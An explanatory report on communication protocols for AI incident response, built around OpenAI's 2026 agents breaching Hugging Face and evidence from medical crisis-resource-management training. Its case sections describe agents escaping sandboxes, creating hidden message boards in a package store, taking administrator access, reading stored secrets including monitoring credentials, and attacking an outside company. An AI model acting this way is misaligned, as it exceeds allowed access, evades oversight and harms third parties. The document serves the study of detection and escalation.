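# Communication protocols for AI incident response inside development teams

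## What a suspected dangerous model demands of a team

AI incident response is the coordinated work of containing a harmful event that involves an AI system, limiting the damage and recovering from it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, defines it similarly and adds that the work often happens under time pressure and uncertainty. Communication protocols are the agreed practices for who tells whom, in what words, over which channel, and who must then act. Hospitals, airlines and the operators of large websites have long had them, and AI developers are now revising theirs. In July 2026, AI agents (models that take actions through software tools) that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts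 AI models and datasets. The remedies in OpenAI's technical report on the breach include clearer rules for escalation, which means passing a concern to someone with more authority or different expertise.

A suspected dangerous model is one whose behaviour gives staff reason to think it may cause serious harm, before anyone has confirmed it. The suspicion can arise at any stage:

- In training, agents start leaving one another messages in a shared software store, as OpenAI's did in May 2026.
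- In testing, a security tool reports that agents taking a hacking test are scanning the company's own network, which happened at OpenAI that June.
- In internal use, to take an invented case, a coding assistant edits the settings of the program that logs its actions.

If an incident is an event that someone with authority has said needs a coordinated response, none of these is one yet. Before anyone declares an incident, somebody has to notice the behaviour, tell others and persuade them that it matters.

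Most formal rules apply only after this stage. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report any "critical safety incident". According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, most of the definition requires harm that has already happened, such as death or injury after developers lose control of a model. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test built to provoke that behaviour. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the deadline as 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A researcher with only one odd transcript has not yet discovered an incident in that sense. Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) leaves a similar gap. It divides the handling of a runaway AI system into detection, verification, response and recovery, but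 treats the first two as out of scope while calling both crucial.

### The people involved

The researchers who own a run see the most detail. They have the transcripts and scores, and they know what the task was supposed to look like. They can usually stop the run, though that means stopping their own work.

An on-call responder is the person scheduled to receive alerts and act on them first. They often see little more than the alert itself, and their authority to act on it varies. At OpenAI, under changes that followed the breach, the most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and whoever answers may end the experiments involved.

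Security staff watch network traffic, log-ins and credentials. They can typically cut off a machine or revoke a password, but they may not know whether a given behaviour is strange for a model. Safety staff can judge that better because they study what models can do and how they misbehave, but they may only be able to advise. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for instance, assesses models and safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leadership. Executives can stop almost anything, including work on a whole family of models, and can decide to warn outsiders, but they rely on summaries from everyone else for the facts.

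These are typical arrangements, and in a small team one person may fill three of the roles. Even a large developer may not have settled them. OpenAI's report lists clarifying decision rights among work still under way. Decision rights are the agreed authority to take a given decision, such as pausing an activity, isolating a system or approving a restart. The report also notes that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams. So seeing the first sign, interpreting it and having the authority to act on it are quite likely to fall to three different people.

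### How it differs from an outage and a cardiac arrest

Most practices that an AI team might borrow come from software operations, aviation or emergency medicine. Website outages and cardiac arrests are useful comparisons because both require several people to respond quickly at the same time.

| | Website outage | Cardiac arrest | Suspected dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of the signal | Error rates climb on a shared graph | The patient has no pulse | An alert or transcript has several innocent readings |
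| Time available | Minutes to hours | Minutes | Unknown |
| Agreement on the right action | High: restore the service | High: follow a standard sequence | Low: stop, restrict, or keep watching |
| Cost of stopping | Low: the service is already failing | Low: the patient has little to lose | Idle hardware, delay, perhaps lost evidence |
| Could the source of trouble read the team's messages? | No, unless an intruder caused it | No | Possibly |

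A model's behaviour is much harder to interpret than an outage. On 4 December 2026, OpenAI's status notice *Elevated error rates in the Agents API* (2026) told customers what was wrong in a single line, and any engineer could check it against a number. According to OpenAI's report on the breach, most of the cheating its models did in training consisted of finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history, and in many cases developers want an agent to find hidden shortcuts. Two competent people can therefore read the same transcript and disagree about whether it shows a threat or a clever solution.

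*Non-technical skills and teamwork in trauma* (Alexandrino, Martinho and colleagues, 2023) describes teams that treat badly injured patients with incomplete information and under intense time pressure. This is probably the closest medical parallel to handling a suspected dangerous model. But trauma teams can assign roles before the patient arrives, and they share a basic order of work: airway, breathing, circulation. They rarely doubt that there is a patient to treat, even when they are unsure what is wrong. An AI team can disagree about whether there is a problem at all, and then about what to do. Stopping the model immediately limits the harm, while leaving it running under close watch may reveal what it is doing. Either can be right, and nobody knows how long the team will have to choose.

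Stopping also has drawbacks, which make people more inclined to wait. Pausing a training run leaves expensive hardware idle and annoys colleagues, and the lost hours can't be recovered if the alarm was false. It is easy to overstate this disruption, since engineers can often resume a run from a saved copy, but it is immediate and affects people the reporter knows, while the harm that stopping might prevent is uncertain.

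The possibility that the model could read the team's messages has no real counterpart in the hospital. Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidental loss of control, which ends once someone breaks the link between the interacting systems, from adversarial loss of control, in which an intelligent opponent adapts to the response. A team that has just begun to suspect a model does not know which it faces. Access to the team's conversation is a plausible worry, since the timeline in OpenAI's report records that the agents obtained working credentials for Hugging Face's messaging platform. Agents could hold credentials without reading the responders' discussion, but responders who learn of the credentials can no longer assume that their discussion is private.

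### Five kinds of communication error

A communication error occurs when a needed message fails in one of five ways. The examples are invented.

- Nobody sends it. A researcher sees agents passing notes, takes it for a quirk of the task and tells no one.
- The intended person does not receive it. The researcher posts a warning in a chat channel that the on-call responder has muted.
- The receiver misunderstands it. "Kill the run" reaches an engineer who stops the evaluation and leaves the training job of the same name going.
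- It goes to someone who cannot act. A contractor hears the concern, has no permission to stop the job and does not know who has.
- Nobody acts on it. The safety lead reads the warning, agrees with it and waits for security to move, while security waits for the safety lead.

The distinctions matter because a remedy for one error may do nothing for another. Having receivers repeat instructions back can alert an engineer who is about to stop the wrong job, but it doesn't help when a researcher has told no one.

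The boundaries between categories are also less firm than a list suggests. When a manager reads a clear warning and decides to carry on, one analyst will record a message that nobody acted on and another will record bad judgement. The choice of label greatly affects the statistics.

### What counts as evidence

In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research ranked incident-response frameworks and playbooks third among AI security priorities for cost-effectiveness. This ranking is expert opinion, and testing whether a practice helps requires a comparison. Studies differ a good deal in how fair their comparisons are.

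In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign people or teams either to use a practice or to carry on as before. With enough teams, the two groups should differ only in the practice and by chance, and researchers can use statistics to estimate how large the chance differences are likely to be. Such trials give the strongest evidence that a practice caused a result. Communication is harder to test this way because people communicate together and copy one another, so researchers often have to assign whole teams or hospitals, which leaves fewer units to compare.

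A simulation study stages an emergency, with a mannequin as the patient or a scripted alert as the outage. Every team can face the same crisis while researchers record every word, which is seldom possible in real emergencies. A simulation study can also be randomised, meaning that people are assigned to groups by chance. Such a study can show that a practice changes what people do in the exercise, but it leaves open whether the practice prevents harm at work months later, when nobody has told them to expect trouble.

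A before-and-after study measures the same workplace before and after a change. At a Canadian teaching hospital, for example, trained observers counted communication failures per operation before and after surgeons, nurses and anaesthesiologists began holding short briefings from a checklist. The weakness is that other things change over the same period. Staff leave and are replaced, and managers tend to introduce a new practice after a bad spell, when results would probably have improved anyway. A comparison group that did not make the change helps a lot, but many such studies have none.

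An observational study records what happens without intervening. In *Communication failures in the operating room* (2004), trained observers spent 90 hours watching 48 operations. They noted 421 exchanges and classed 129 as failures because the content, audience, purpose or timing was flawed. A study like this can show how common a problem is and what tends to accompany it, but it cannot easily show cause, because teams that communicate badly may also be tired, inexperienced or busy with harder cases.

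Last, an incident report reconstructs a single event. It can reveal a mechanism that nobody had thought to test, such as a warning that reached someone without the authority to act, and such reports provide most of the direct evidence available for AI developers. But its writers already know the outcome, and often the organisation that had the accident wrote it. With only one case, it also can't show whether better communication would have changed what happened.

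No published trial appears to have tested any of these practices on a machine-learning team. Applying findings from operating theatres to these teams is therefore an inference, however strong the results are in medicine.

### The "70 to 80% of errors" claim

Arguments for communication training often open with an estimate of how many errors poor communication causes. Alexandrino and colleagues, citing another work, put it at 70 to 80% of errors in healthcare. This figure is poorly sourced. Clapper and Ching (2020), in *Debunking the Myth That the Majority of Medical Errors Are Attributed to Communication*, traced one version to a presentation from the Joint Commission, the body that evaluates American hospitals. The presenter told them that 70% of the errors *due to communication*, not of all errors, had involved communication among staff. They also found a policy brief that blamed 70% of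 medical errors on breakdowns in team interaction. Its source was a book review that gave a different figure (more than 80%) for a different thing (missing or mistaken communication).

Clapper and Ching then reviewed 42 research articles. Wrong actions dominated in 20 of them, failures to act in six, and miscommunication in only four. This is good evidence against the popular claim, but a poor estimate of miscommunication's true share of errors, because it counts articles, not errors. The result also depends on how Clapper and Ching classified errors. They attributed many defective patient handovers to faulty judgement, poor memory or neglected handover tools, but another reader would attribute them to failed communication.

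*Impacts of Communication Type and Quality on Patient Safety Incidents* (Keshtkar, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) gives a better estimate, based on a review of 46 studies. In the four that looked for a sole cause, poor communication was the only identified cause of a median 13.2% of incidents. In the other 42, it contributed alongside other causes to a median of 24.0%, and the middle half of those studies ranged from 12.0% to 46.8%. The review rated the strength of the evidence low or very low.

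The estimates vary largely because people count communication failures differently. CRICO, a group affiliated with the insurers of Harvard's hospitals, found such failures in 29.5% of about 23,000 malpractice cases, according to Clapper and Ching. Yet Patient Safety Solutions' *Communication Failures and Malpractice* (2022) describes a study by Humphrey and colleagues that found them in 49% of a random sample of claims from CRICO's own database, for an overlapping period. About half of those failures were between staff and patients, which has no obvious equivalent in a software team. The figure also depends on which error in a sequence the analyst counts. The highest figure Clapper and Ching found, 67%, came from Woolf and colleagues, who traced sequences of mistakes in family doctors' error reports. Communication errors started the sequences behind about two thirds of the final errors, but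 83% of the final errors were mistakes in treatment or diagnosis, so the same reports could be used to emphasize either communication or clinical skill.

Even if the 80% figure were correct, it would not show that any particular practice works, because it describes only cases that went wrong. The operating-room observers watched operations that had not been selected for accidents, and they found flaws in three out of ten exchanges, an average of between two and three per operation. When flawed exchanges are that common, an investigator will find one before almost any accident, whether or not it made a difference. Learning whether such flaws make a difference requires comparing teams that communicate well with teams that communicate badly. Keshtkar and colleagues reviewed 46 studies, none of which made that comparison, and they call for randomised trials of communication practices that measure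 patient safety itself.

Suppose poor communication plays a part in a share *s* of incidents, and a given practice would prevent a fraction *e* of those. The practice then reduces incidents by *s* × *e*. If *s* is 24% and *e* is 10%, the reduction is 2.4%. If *s* is 80% but the practice corrects misheard instructions when the real problem is that nobody sends warnings, *e* is zero and the practice prevents no incidents. The often-quoted percentages are all attempts to estimate *s*, but a team deciding whether to adopt a practice needs to know *e*.

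## How warnings travelled inside OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July 2026. Staff had seen signs of trouble three times before then, first about 46 days earlier. The company didn't learn that its own models were responsible until nine days after the break-in. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August.

ExploitGym is a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. Artifactory is a store of software packages that OpenAI ran inside its research environment so that agents could install tools without going to the internet. OpenAI kept the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and meant most of them to work alone. The agents found ways to use Artifactory to leave one another notes and to reach the internet.

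### Three sightings and a restart

An agent posted the first note on 12 May, asking for a missing file. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI does not name the team or describe what it did next. On the same day, agents in unrelated research used other people's exposed credentials to create material on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found nothing to connect that episode with the July attack, but it shows how much anyone following up in late May could have found.

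The sighting was also valuable because of its timing. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) uses dates from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference and reports that training of a "highly persistent" experimental model began on 11 June, 16 days after the sighting. This was apparently the model that later led the attack, and it trained while the message board and the route to the internet were both open. According to OpenAI's blog post accompanying the technical report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), severe forms of unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to this model. Acting on the sighting in late May might therefore have produced a better-behaved model as well as a safer test.

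On 27 June, 32 days after the first sighting, a security tool raised an alert about scanning of OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym evaluation and worked out that its agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way into other systems. The on-call staff then advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

OpenAI gives no reason for that advice. One likely reason is that ExploitGym asks models to hack, so an alert about hacking can look like a normal part of the test. A model that scanned the network while filling in a spreadsheet would probably have worried people more. The advice came a day after agents obtained administrator access to Artifactory, and it is unclear whether the responders knew about that access.

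The agents carried on for another week, until their traffic knocked Artifactory offline late on 4 July. Engineers recognise an outage as an emergency, and they responded much more strongly to this one than they had to the alert. On 5 July, eight days after the alert, staff restoring the service found an unauthorised administrator account, along with added software that could run commands. They opened a security incident, took the system offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt version running by early the next morning.

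The leaders responsible for detection and response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another. According to OpenAI, even the existence of the message board was "not apparent" to them, although responders had identified it on 27 June. OpenAI had kept the old system's storage, so the messages could presumably still be read.

The rebuild cleared the message board only as a side effect. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. It approved a restart on 7 July, two days after opening the incident. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research later studied the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the first runs in their data began at about 21:00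 UTC that evening. By 00:06 on 8 July agents were back on the internet, and before the end of that day they had a new message board.

### From the breach to the last checkpoint

Nobody at OpenAI noticed the attack while it was happening. It began early on 11 July, four days after the restart. Roughly 1,200 agents used the new message board, by METR's count, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had programs that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it was not running them on these evaluations. Hugging Face's monitoring detected the intrusion, and its staff shut the agents out on 13 July.

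Hugging Face went public on 16 July, five days after the attack began. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the intrusion from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, apparently using a tool built for security research. The company did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI got in touch on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected its own data. (Willison lists this contact under 16 July.)

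At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool at OpenAI flagged odd activity involving Artifactory accounts. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

The weekend may have contributed to the delay. The 19 July alert came at about five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The 27 June alert, the 4 July outage and the start of the attack all fell on Saturdays. OpenAI has not linked any of this to staffing, so the connection is a guess. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that weekend cover had been a weakness there.

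OpenAI discovered the connection on 20 July, more or less by chance. Its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and they asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the breach, and that its own investigation had also turned up the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server. By then nine days had passed since the attack began, and four since Hugging Face had announced it. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

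Containment took longer. By 23 July, someone had reported that nothing involving that family of models was still running. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model at the centre of the attack and of models derived from it. It is unclear how much of that activity was still going on at the time of the earlier report. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, OpenAI found and shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family, which was still handling a little traffic.

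### Lost information or bad judgement

At some of these points, the person who needed a fact didn't have it, although someone else did, while at others people had the fact but drew the wrong conclusion from it. A better reporting channel can help only with the first problem.

| Missed chance | Days from the breach | Main failure | Likely communication error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May: a team sees the message board and the internet access | About 46 before | Information | Not sent, or sent to someone who could not act |
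| 27 June: on-call staff advise against stopping | 14 before | Judgement | Not acted on |
| 27 June to 5 July: response leaders do not learn of the message board | 14 to 6 before | Information | Not sent, not received or misunderstood |
| 7 July: OpenAI restarts the evaluations | 4 before | Judgement, on incomplete information | None of its own |
| 17 July: OpenAI responds to the disclosure as a customer | 6 after | Some of each | Misunderstood |
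| 23 July: a report that all the models' workloads have stopped | 12 after | Incomplete knowledge | None that fits |

OpenAI describes the events but does not classify them, so all of these classifications are inferences. OpenAI acknowledges in its blog post that weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early warnings contributed to the incident, but it does not link those weaknesses to a particular decision.

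The clearest loss of information came between 27 June, when responders knew about the message board, and 5 July, when the leaders handling a compromise of the same system did not. Several errors could explain this. Nobody may have passed the finding on, the leaders may never have opened the ticket that contained it, or they may have read it and thought it was a minor detail.

Even less is known about late May. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that staff who saw the message board decided "not to run that information up the chain". OpenAI has said only that staff saw the board, not that they chose to withhold what they saw. The team may have told a manager who had no say over the training run, or posted a note in a channel that no responder read.

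The advice of 27 June could partly be the result of a message that went missing in May. It looks like bad judgement, since the responders had worked out much of what the agents were doing. But they may not have known that the notes in May came from ordinary training tasks, such as one that needed a protein database, so the behaviour was not limited to hacking tests. Had the on-call staff known this, they would have found the innocent explanation harder to believe.

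Restarting on 7 July was mostly a matter of judgement too. Even without the message board, OpenAI had good reason to be careful, because agents had taken administrator control of an internal system through a previously unknown flaw. Responders repaired the flaw, and the company let more agents back in. Anyone who knew about the message board would have had another reason to hesitate, because repairing the flaw in Artifactory did not change the models' tendency to look for other agents and cooperate with them.

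Hugging Face's disclosure was harder to interpret because the company could not name the model. OpenAI responded as a possible victim. But 12 days earlier, OpenAI's responders had dealt with agents that broke into an internal system during a hacking test. If those responders saw the disclosure, they might have asked whether any of the traffic came from OpenAI. The answer would have linked the two cases three days sooner if Hugging Face already had the address of OpenAI's server in its logs on 17 July.

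Somebody sent the report of 23 July and the right people presumably received it, but it was incomplete. The most likely cause is that nobody had a full list of where the models were running. This failure doesn't match any of the five kinds of communication error.

There was no communication error during the attack itself, because nobody at OpenAI had anything to report. The company lacked monitoring at the time. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be a little generous, since the company has used hindsight from this incident to improve its monitoring. The person who receives an alert also has to find it convincing. On 27 June, the people who received an alert investigated it competently and then let the evaluation run.

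That decision is also the main reason to doubt that better reporting would have prevented the breach. If senior staff had learned in May or June that agents were cooperating across separate tasks, they might have paused training or kept the evaluations closed. But the responders who had identified the message board saw no need to stop. They would probably have told leaders the same, and the leaders could easily have agreed.

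### OpenAI's two accounts of its detection

OpenAI (2026) first explained the breach on 21 July, in a post it called preliminary. The company recounted how its models had found a way to run code on Hugging Face's servers, then wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally".

In August, OpenAI gave a different account, in which the alert of 19 July came from agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems. The company now describes that activity as separate from the chain of events that led to the compromise of Hugging Face. Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion six days before that alert and announced it three days before. Its disclosure is especially good evidence on this point because Hugging Face wrote it before anyone knew that OpenAI was involved. OpenAI connected the two cases only when it asked about the credentials.

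The July sentence is accurate about the internal activity but misleading about the attack on Hugging Face, which most readers would have thought it described. In OpenAI's defence, it had made the connection only the day before, and in the same post it credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its own servers. But OpenAI mentioned none of the earlier warnings in the post or in the updates it added on 28 and 29 July. The sightings of late May and 27 June became public only on 26 August.

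Even on that day, OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the blog post that they "should have", which is much closer to an admission of fault.

### Gaps in the public record

OpenAI investigated itself with help from CrowdStrike, a security firm it had retained to assist its outside lawyers. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in the week its August report came out. A company in that position has reason to be brief about what individual employees decided, and the report covers the advice of 27 June in one sentence. Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI included no reasoning from its employees, and without it outsiders can't tell a careless decision from a careful one that turned out badly. *OpenAI, independent firms publish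 reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes OpenAI's account as notably less technical than Hugging Face's own post-mortem, which includes code and evidence from its systems.

Some of the missing detail may belong in a separate review, still under way in August, of how OpenAI responds to such incidents. Other messages may be missing altogether. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that executives had disregarded two employees' earlier warnings about monitoring.

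The outside investigation does little to fill these gaps because it was mainly about the agents. Three people from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They agreed not to assess the company's own investigation, and the period they examined, 26 June to 13 July, left out the first sighting, the customer enquiry and the matching of credentials. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, although METR states that the company removed nothing important to the conclusions except where marked. Jackson and Ford (2026) object in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that the company under investigation chose the investigators and decided what they saw.

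The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. Several said that the models involved had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May. Researchers may therefore have widely known about this behavior while response leaders did not, which would be a much worse loss of information than a single overlooked sighting. But the conversations took place in late July and August, after OpenAI had begun reconstructing what happened, so the researchers may have learned about it only in retrospect.

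### Other escapes in 2026

OpenAI handled at least one other escape more firmly. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) briefly describes a pre-release model that got out of its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, after which OpenAI paused it. A post on an outside website is hard to explain as normal test behaviour, which may be why staff stopped that model but let the ExploitGym evaluation continue.

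According to Sabin, Anthropic and Meta both said in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Sabin does not describe how either company found out. Staff might have gone back through old records after learning from OpenAI's case what to look for, or they might have known already and waited to disclose. A proper comparison with OpenAI would require knowing who first noticed each intrusion and how many days passed before the news reached someone who could stop the model.

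## Crisis resource management training and its effect on error

OpenAI's responders let the evaluation run on 27 June although they knew much of what the agents were doing. Hospitals use crisis resource management (CRM) training to prepare staff for decisions under pressure. The training covers leadership, communication and use of help during emergencies. Medicine adapted it from aviation's crew resource management.

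### From the cockpit to the operating theatre

In March 1977, two jumbo jets collided on a runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people. One captain had started his take-off without clearance and dismissed his flight engineer's question about whether the other aircraft was still on the runway. In December 1978, a United Airlines crew circled near Portland, Oregon, while they dealt with a landing-gear problem, until the plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. The captain's colleagues had mentioned the fuel, but he did not realize how little time was left. In both cockpits, another crew member had at least suspected the danger.

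NASA held a workshop on this kind of accident in 1979, and United began a course for its crews in 1981. Around 1990, David Gaba, Steven Howard and their colleagues at Stanford developed a version for anaesthetists, who practised emergencies on a mannequin in a realistic operating room. In 2006, the US health and defence departments released TeamSTEPPS (Team Strategies and Tools to Enhance Performance and Patient Safety), a curriculum that covers routine care as well as crises.

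*Does crew resource management training work?*, a 2006 review of 28 published evaluations, described the training's true impact as still undetermined, even in aviation. CRM had a strong reputation when hospitals adopted it, and Alexandrino and colleagues write that it has made flying significantly safer. Its contribution to airline safety is hard to measure because fatal accidents are rare and airlines adopted the training while aircraft and air traffic control were also improving. The medical evidence is more informative because hospitals have far more bad outcomes to count.

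### A course and a simulated cardiac arrest

CRM has no standard syllabus. Science Trends' *From aviation to healthcare* describes a review of 61 studies in healthcare, prompted by doubt about whether two teams that had both taken "CRM training" would have learned the same things. For trauma teams, Alexandrino and colleagues list five skills:

- **Situational awareness** is knowing what is happening and what is likely to happen next. While a patient is still in the scanner, a good leader has already decided what to do for each possible result.
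- **Role allocation** means giving each task to a particular person, and moving people when one is overwhelmed and another has nothing to do.
- **Decision-making** includes noticing when instinct is risky. An inexperienced surgeon may try to clamp a bleeding vessel immediately, while an experienced one presses on it, checks with the anaesthetist and asks for better light.
- **Leadership** involves inviting input, and letting someone else lead when a delicate procedure takes up all of the leader's attention.
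- **Communication** includes short pauses in which the leader tells everyone the current state and the plan.

Courses teach these skills mainly through simulation. Alexandrino and colleagues argue from teaching experience that people nearly always name the right course of action when they discuss a case in a classroom, but are much more likely to act on impulse when they face the same case in a simulation.

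*The impact of clinical result acquisition and interpretation on task performance* (Rizkalla, Garcia-Jorda and colleagues, 2022) analyses a scenario that shows how a session can create that pressure. A team is treating a mannequin representing a very sick child. Seconds before the child's heart stops pumping, someone phones with test results or hands over a printout. The results are plausible but would not change the immediate treatment. The team should start chest compressions within 30 seconds and deliver an electric shock within two minutes, while someone also deals with the results.

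In the debriefing straight afterwards, an instructor typically lets people say how the scenario felt, reviews what happened, often with a video recording, and asks what they would change. Here, the instructor might stop the recording at the phone call and ask what the leader was thinking about. A nurse might mention that she saw the monitor change but assumed the doctor beside her had seen it too. The team could then agree that whoever notices a change will announce it to everyone, and try that in the next scenario.

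Rizkalla and colleagues compared 40 teams before and after a one-day course. When the results came by telephone, the median time to start compressions fell from 49 seconds to 24, and the time to the first shock fell from 147 seconds to 110. The improvement was similar when the results came as printouts. These are large gains, but the study had no untrained comparison group, and the teams may have been faster partly because they had got used to the simulator.

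### What trained staff learn and do

Evaluators usually sort the results of training into Donald Kirkpatrick's four levels: participants' reactions, what they learn, how they behave afterwards, and outcomes such as deaths. In *Saving Lives*, Hughes, Gregory and colleagues (2016) pooled studies of team training in healthcare and found improvements at all four levels, with effect sizes from *d* = 0.37 to *d* = 0.89. Here *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained person would do better than about 64% of untrained people at the lower figure and about 81% at the higher one.

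Participants' reactions are the least informative level of evaluation, because people can enjoy a course without changing what they do. The evidence on learning is better but often subjective. *Effectiveness of non-technical skills training for healthcare professionals in emergency departments* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 studies, most of which covered courses lasting a working day or less. Knowledge, confidence and attitudes to teamwork consistently improved, but 12 studies were before-and-after comparisons without a control group, and many relied on participants' self-ratings.

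Hughes and colleagues propose that the levels form a chain in which staff learn something and use it at work, and patients then benefit. Their data fit this account, but one finding in Papageorgiou, Brodowski and colleagues' *Practical obstetric multi-professional training (PROMPT)* (2025) raises doubts about the first link, between learning something and using it. Nineteen six-person teams treated a simulated patient having seizures in pregnancy, and those whose members scored higher on a knowledge test were no quicker to give the essential drug. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate relationship, but the result suggests that a written quiz is a poor way to judge whether a team is ready.

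Evidence that training changes behaviour is considerably stronger. Zhang and colleagues found better overall teamwork in ten studies, including both randomised trials in their review, one of which observed leaders during real trauma care. They rate this evidence as moderately certain. In *A Meta-Analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training*, O’Dea, O’Connor and Keogh (2014) also found large effects on knowledge and behaviour in acute care, though they called for longer studies across more hospitals. In *The effectiveness of teamwork training on teamwork behaviors and team performance*, McEwan, Ruissen and colleagues pooled only controlled experiments, from many fields besides medicine, and found medium-sized benefits across 72 programmes and 8,439 participants. This is probably the most relevant result for a software company, because it isn't specific to hospitals.

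The reviews disagree about debriefing. Zhang and colleagues associate the best results with high-quality debriefing, while Hughes and colleagues found that programmes with feedback were less effective. Both reviews compared courses that also differed in many other ways, so neither establishes the effect of debriefing itself.

### Whether fewer patients die

Infection Control Today's *Team-Trained Healthcare Staff Can Reduce Patient Deaths by 15 Percent* reports that Hughes and colleagues found 15% fewer deaths and 19% fewer medical errors. These averages are encouraging, but they are only as reliable as the studies behind them, and the results of the two best-known large studies seem to conflict.

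*Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, 2010) followed the introduction of team training in hospitals run by the Veterans Health Administration, the US health service for former soldiers, and found a benefit. *Effects of Teamwork Training on Adverse Outcomes and Process of Care* (Nielsen, Goldman and colleagues, 2007), a randomised trial in labour wards, did not.

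| | Veterans' hospitals | Labour wards |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | 74 trained, 34 not yet trained | 7 trained, 8 untrained |
| How sites got the training | By schedule and readiness | At random |
| Training | Two months' preparation, one day on site, a year of coaching calls | About four hours per person, plus new team structures |
| Cases | 182,409 operations | 28,536 deliveries |
| Measure of harm | Deaths within 30 days | Deliveries with any of ten adverse outcomes |
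| Change at trained sites | 17 to 14 per 1,000 | 9.0% to 8.3% |
| Change at untrained sites | 15 to 14 per 1,000 | 9.4% to 7.2% |

In the veterans' hospitals, deaths fell by 18% at trained sites and 7% at untrained ones. The obvious worry is that the trained hospitals started out worse and both groups finished at the same rate, so the trained ones may only have been recovering from a bad year. Neily and colleagues dealt with this by comparing hospitals that had similar death rates, sizes and other characteristics at the start. The decline was then about 50% greater at the trained sites, with a 95% confidence interval from 10% to 107%. (This figure is easy to misread. *Dedicated teams to optimize quality and safety of surgery*, a later review, reports it as a fall in deaths of almost 50%.)

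Deaths also fell by a further 0.5 per 1,000 operations for each additional quarter a hospital had spent in the programme. Neily and colleagues treat this as a sign that the training caused the improvement. The evidence is weaker than it looks because it comes from comparing different hospitals, of which 16 had one quarter of training in the year measured and 14 had all four. Regional directors had chosen their preferred dates partly according to how ready each hospital was, so well-organised hospitals may have started sooner and improved more for other reasons. In addition, the follow-up year was 2008 for 32 of the trained hospitals but 2007 for all the untrained ones.

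Even so, this is reasonably good evidence that the programme saved lives, and *Association between implementation of a medical team training program and surgical morbidity* (Young-Xu, Neily and Mills, 2011) found fewer complications in the same hospitals. The evidence about crises is less clear. The programme's main requirement was a briefing before each operation and a debriefing after it, and staff recalled briefings that had revealed a patient on blood thinners or a missing implant before anything had gone wrong. For an AI developer, the closest equivalent would be a discussion before a risky evaluation begins, and the study gives little reason to expect better decisions after an alarm.

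In the labour wards, the trained hospitals improved less than the untrained ones, although the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial was also much less informative than 28,536 deliveries would suggest. Deliveries at the same hospital resemble one another, since the same staff and policies affect them all. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of cases by a "design effect":

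1 + (*n* − 1) × *ICC*

Here *n* is the number of cases per hospital, and *ICC*, the intracluster correlation coefficient, measures how alike cases within the same hospital are on a scale from 0 to 1. After the training, the hospitals recorded about 1,390 deliveries each, and the *ICC* was only 0.015. The design effect was still about 22, so the 20,863 deliveries in that period provided roughly as much information as 950 unrelated ones.

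As a result, the trial was compatible with anything from 3.2 percentage points fewer bad outcomes in the trained hospitals to 5.6 more. An 18% reduction like the one in the veterans' hospitals would have been about 1.3 points, well within that range, so the two studies do not contradict each other. Nielsen and colleagues calculate that a trial would need 11 to 13 hospitals in each group to have a good chance of detecting even a 40% reduction. The same calculation would apply to a trial among AI developers, and there may be too few of them to run one.

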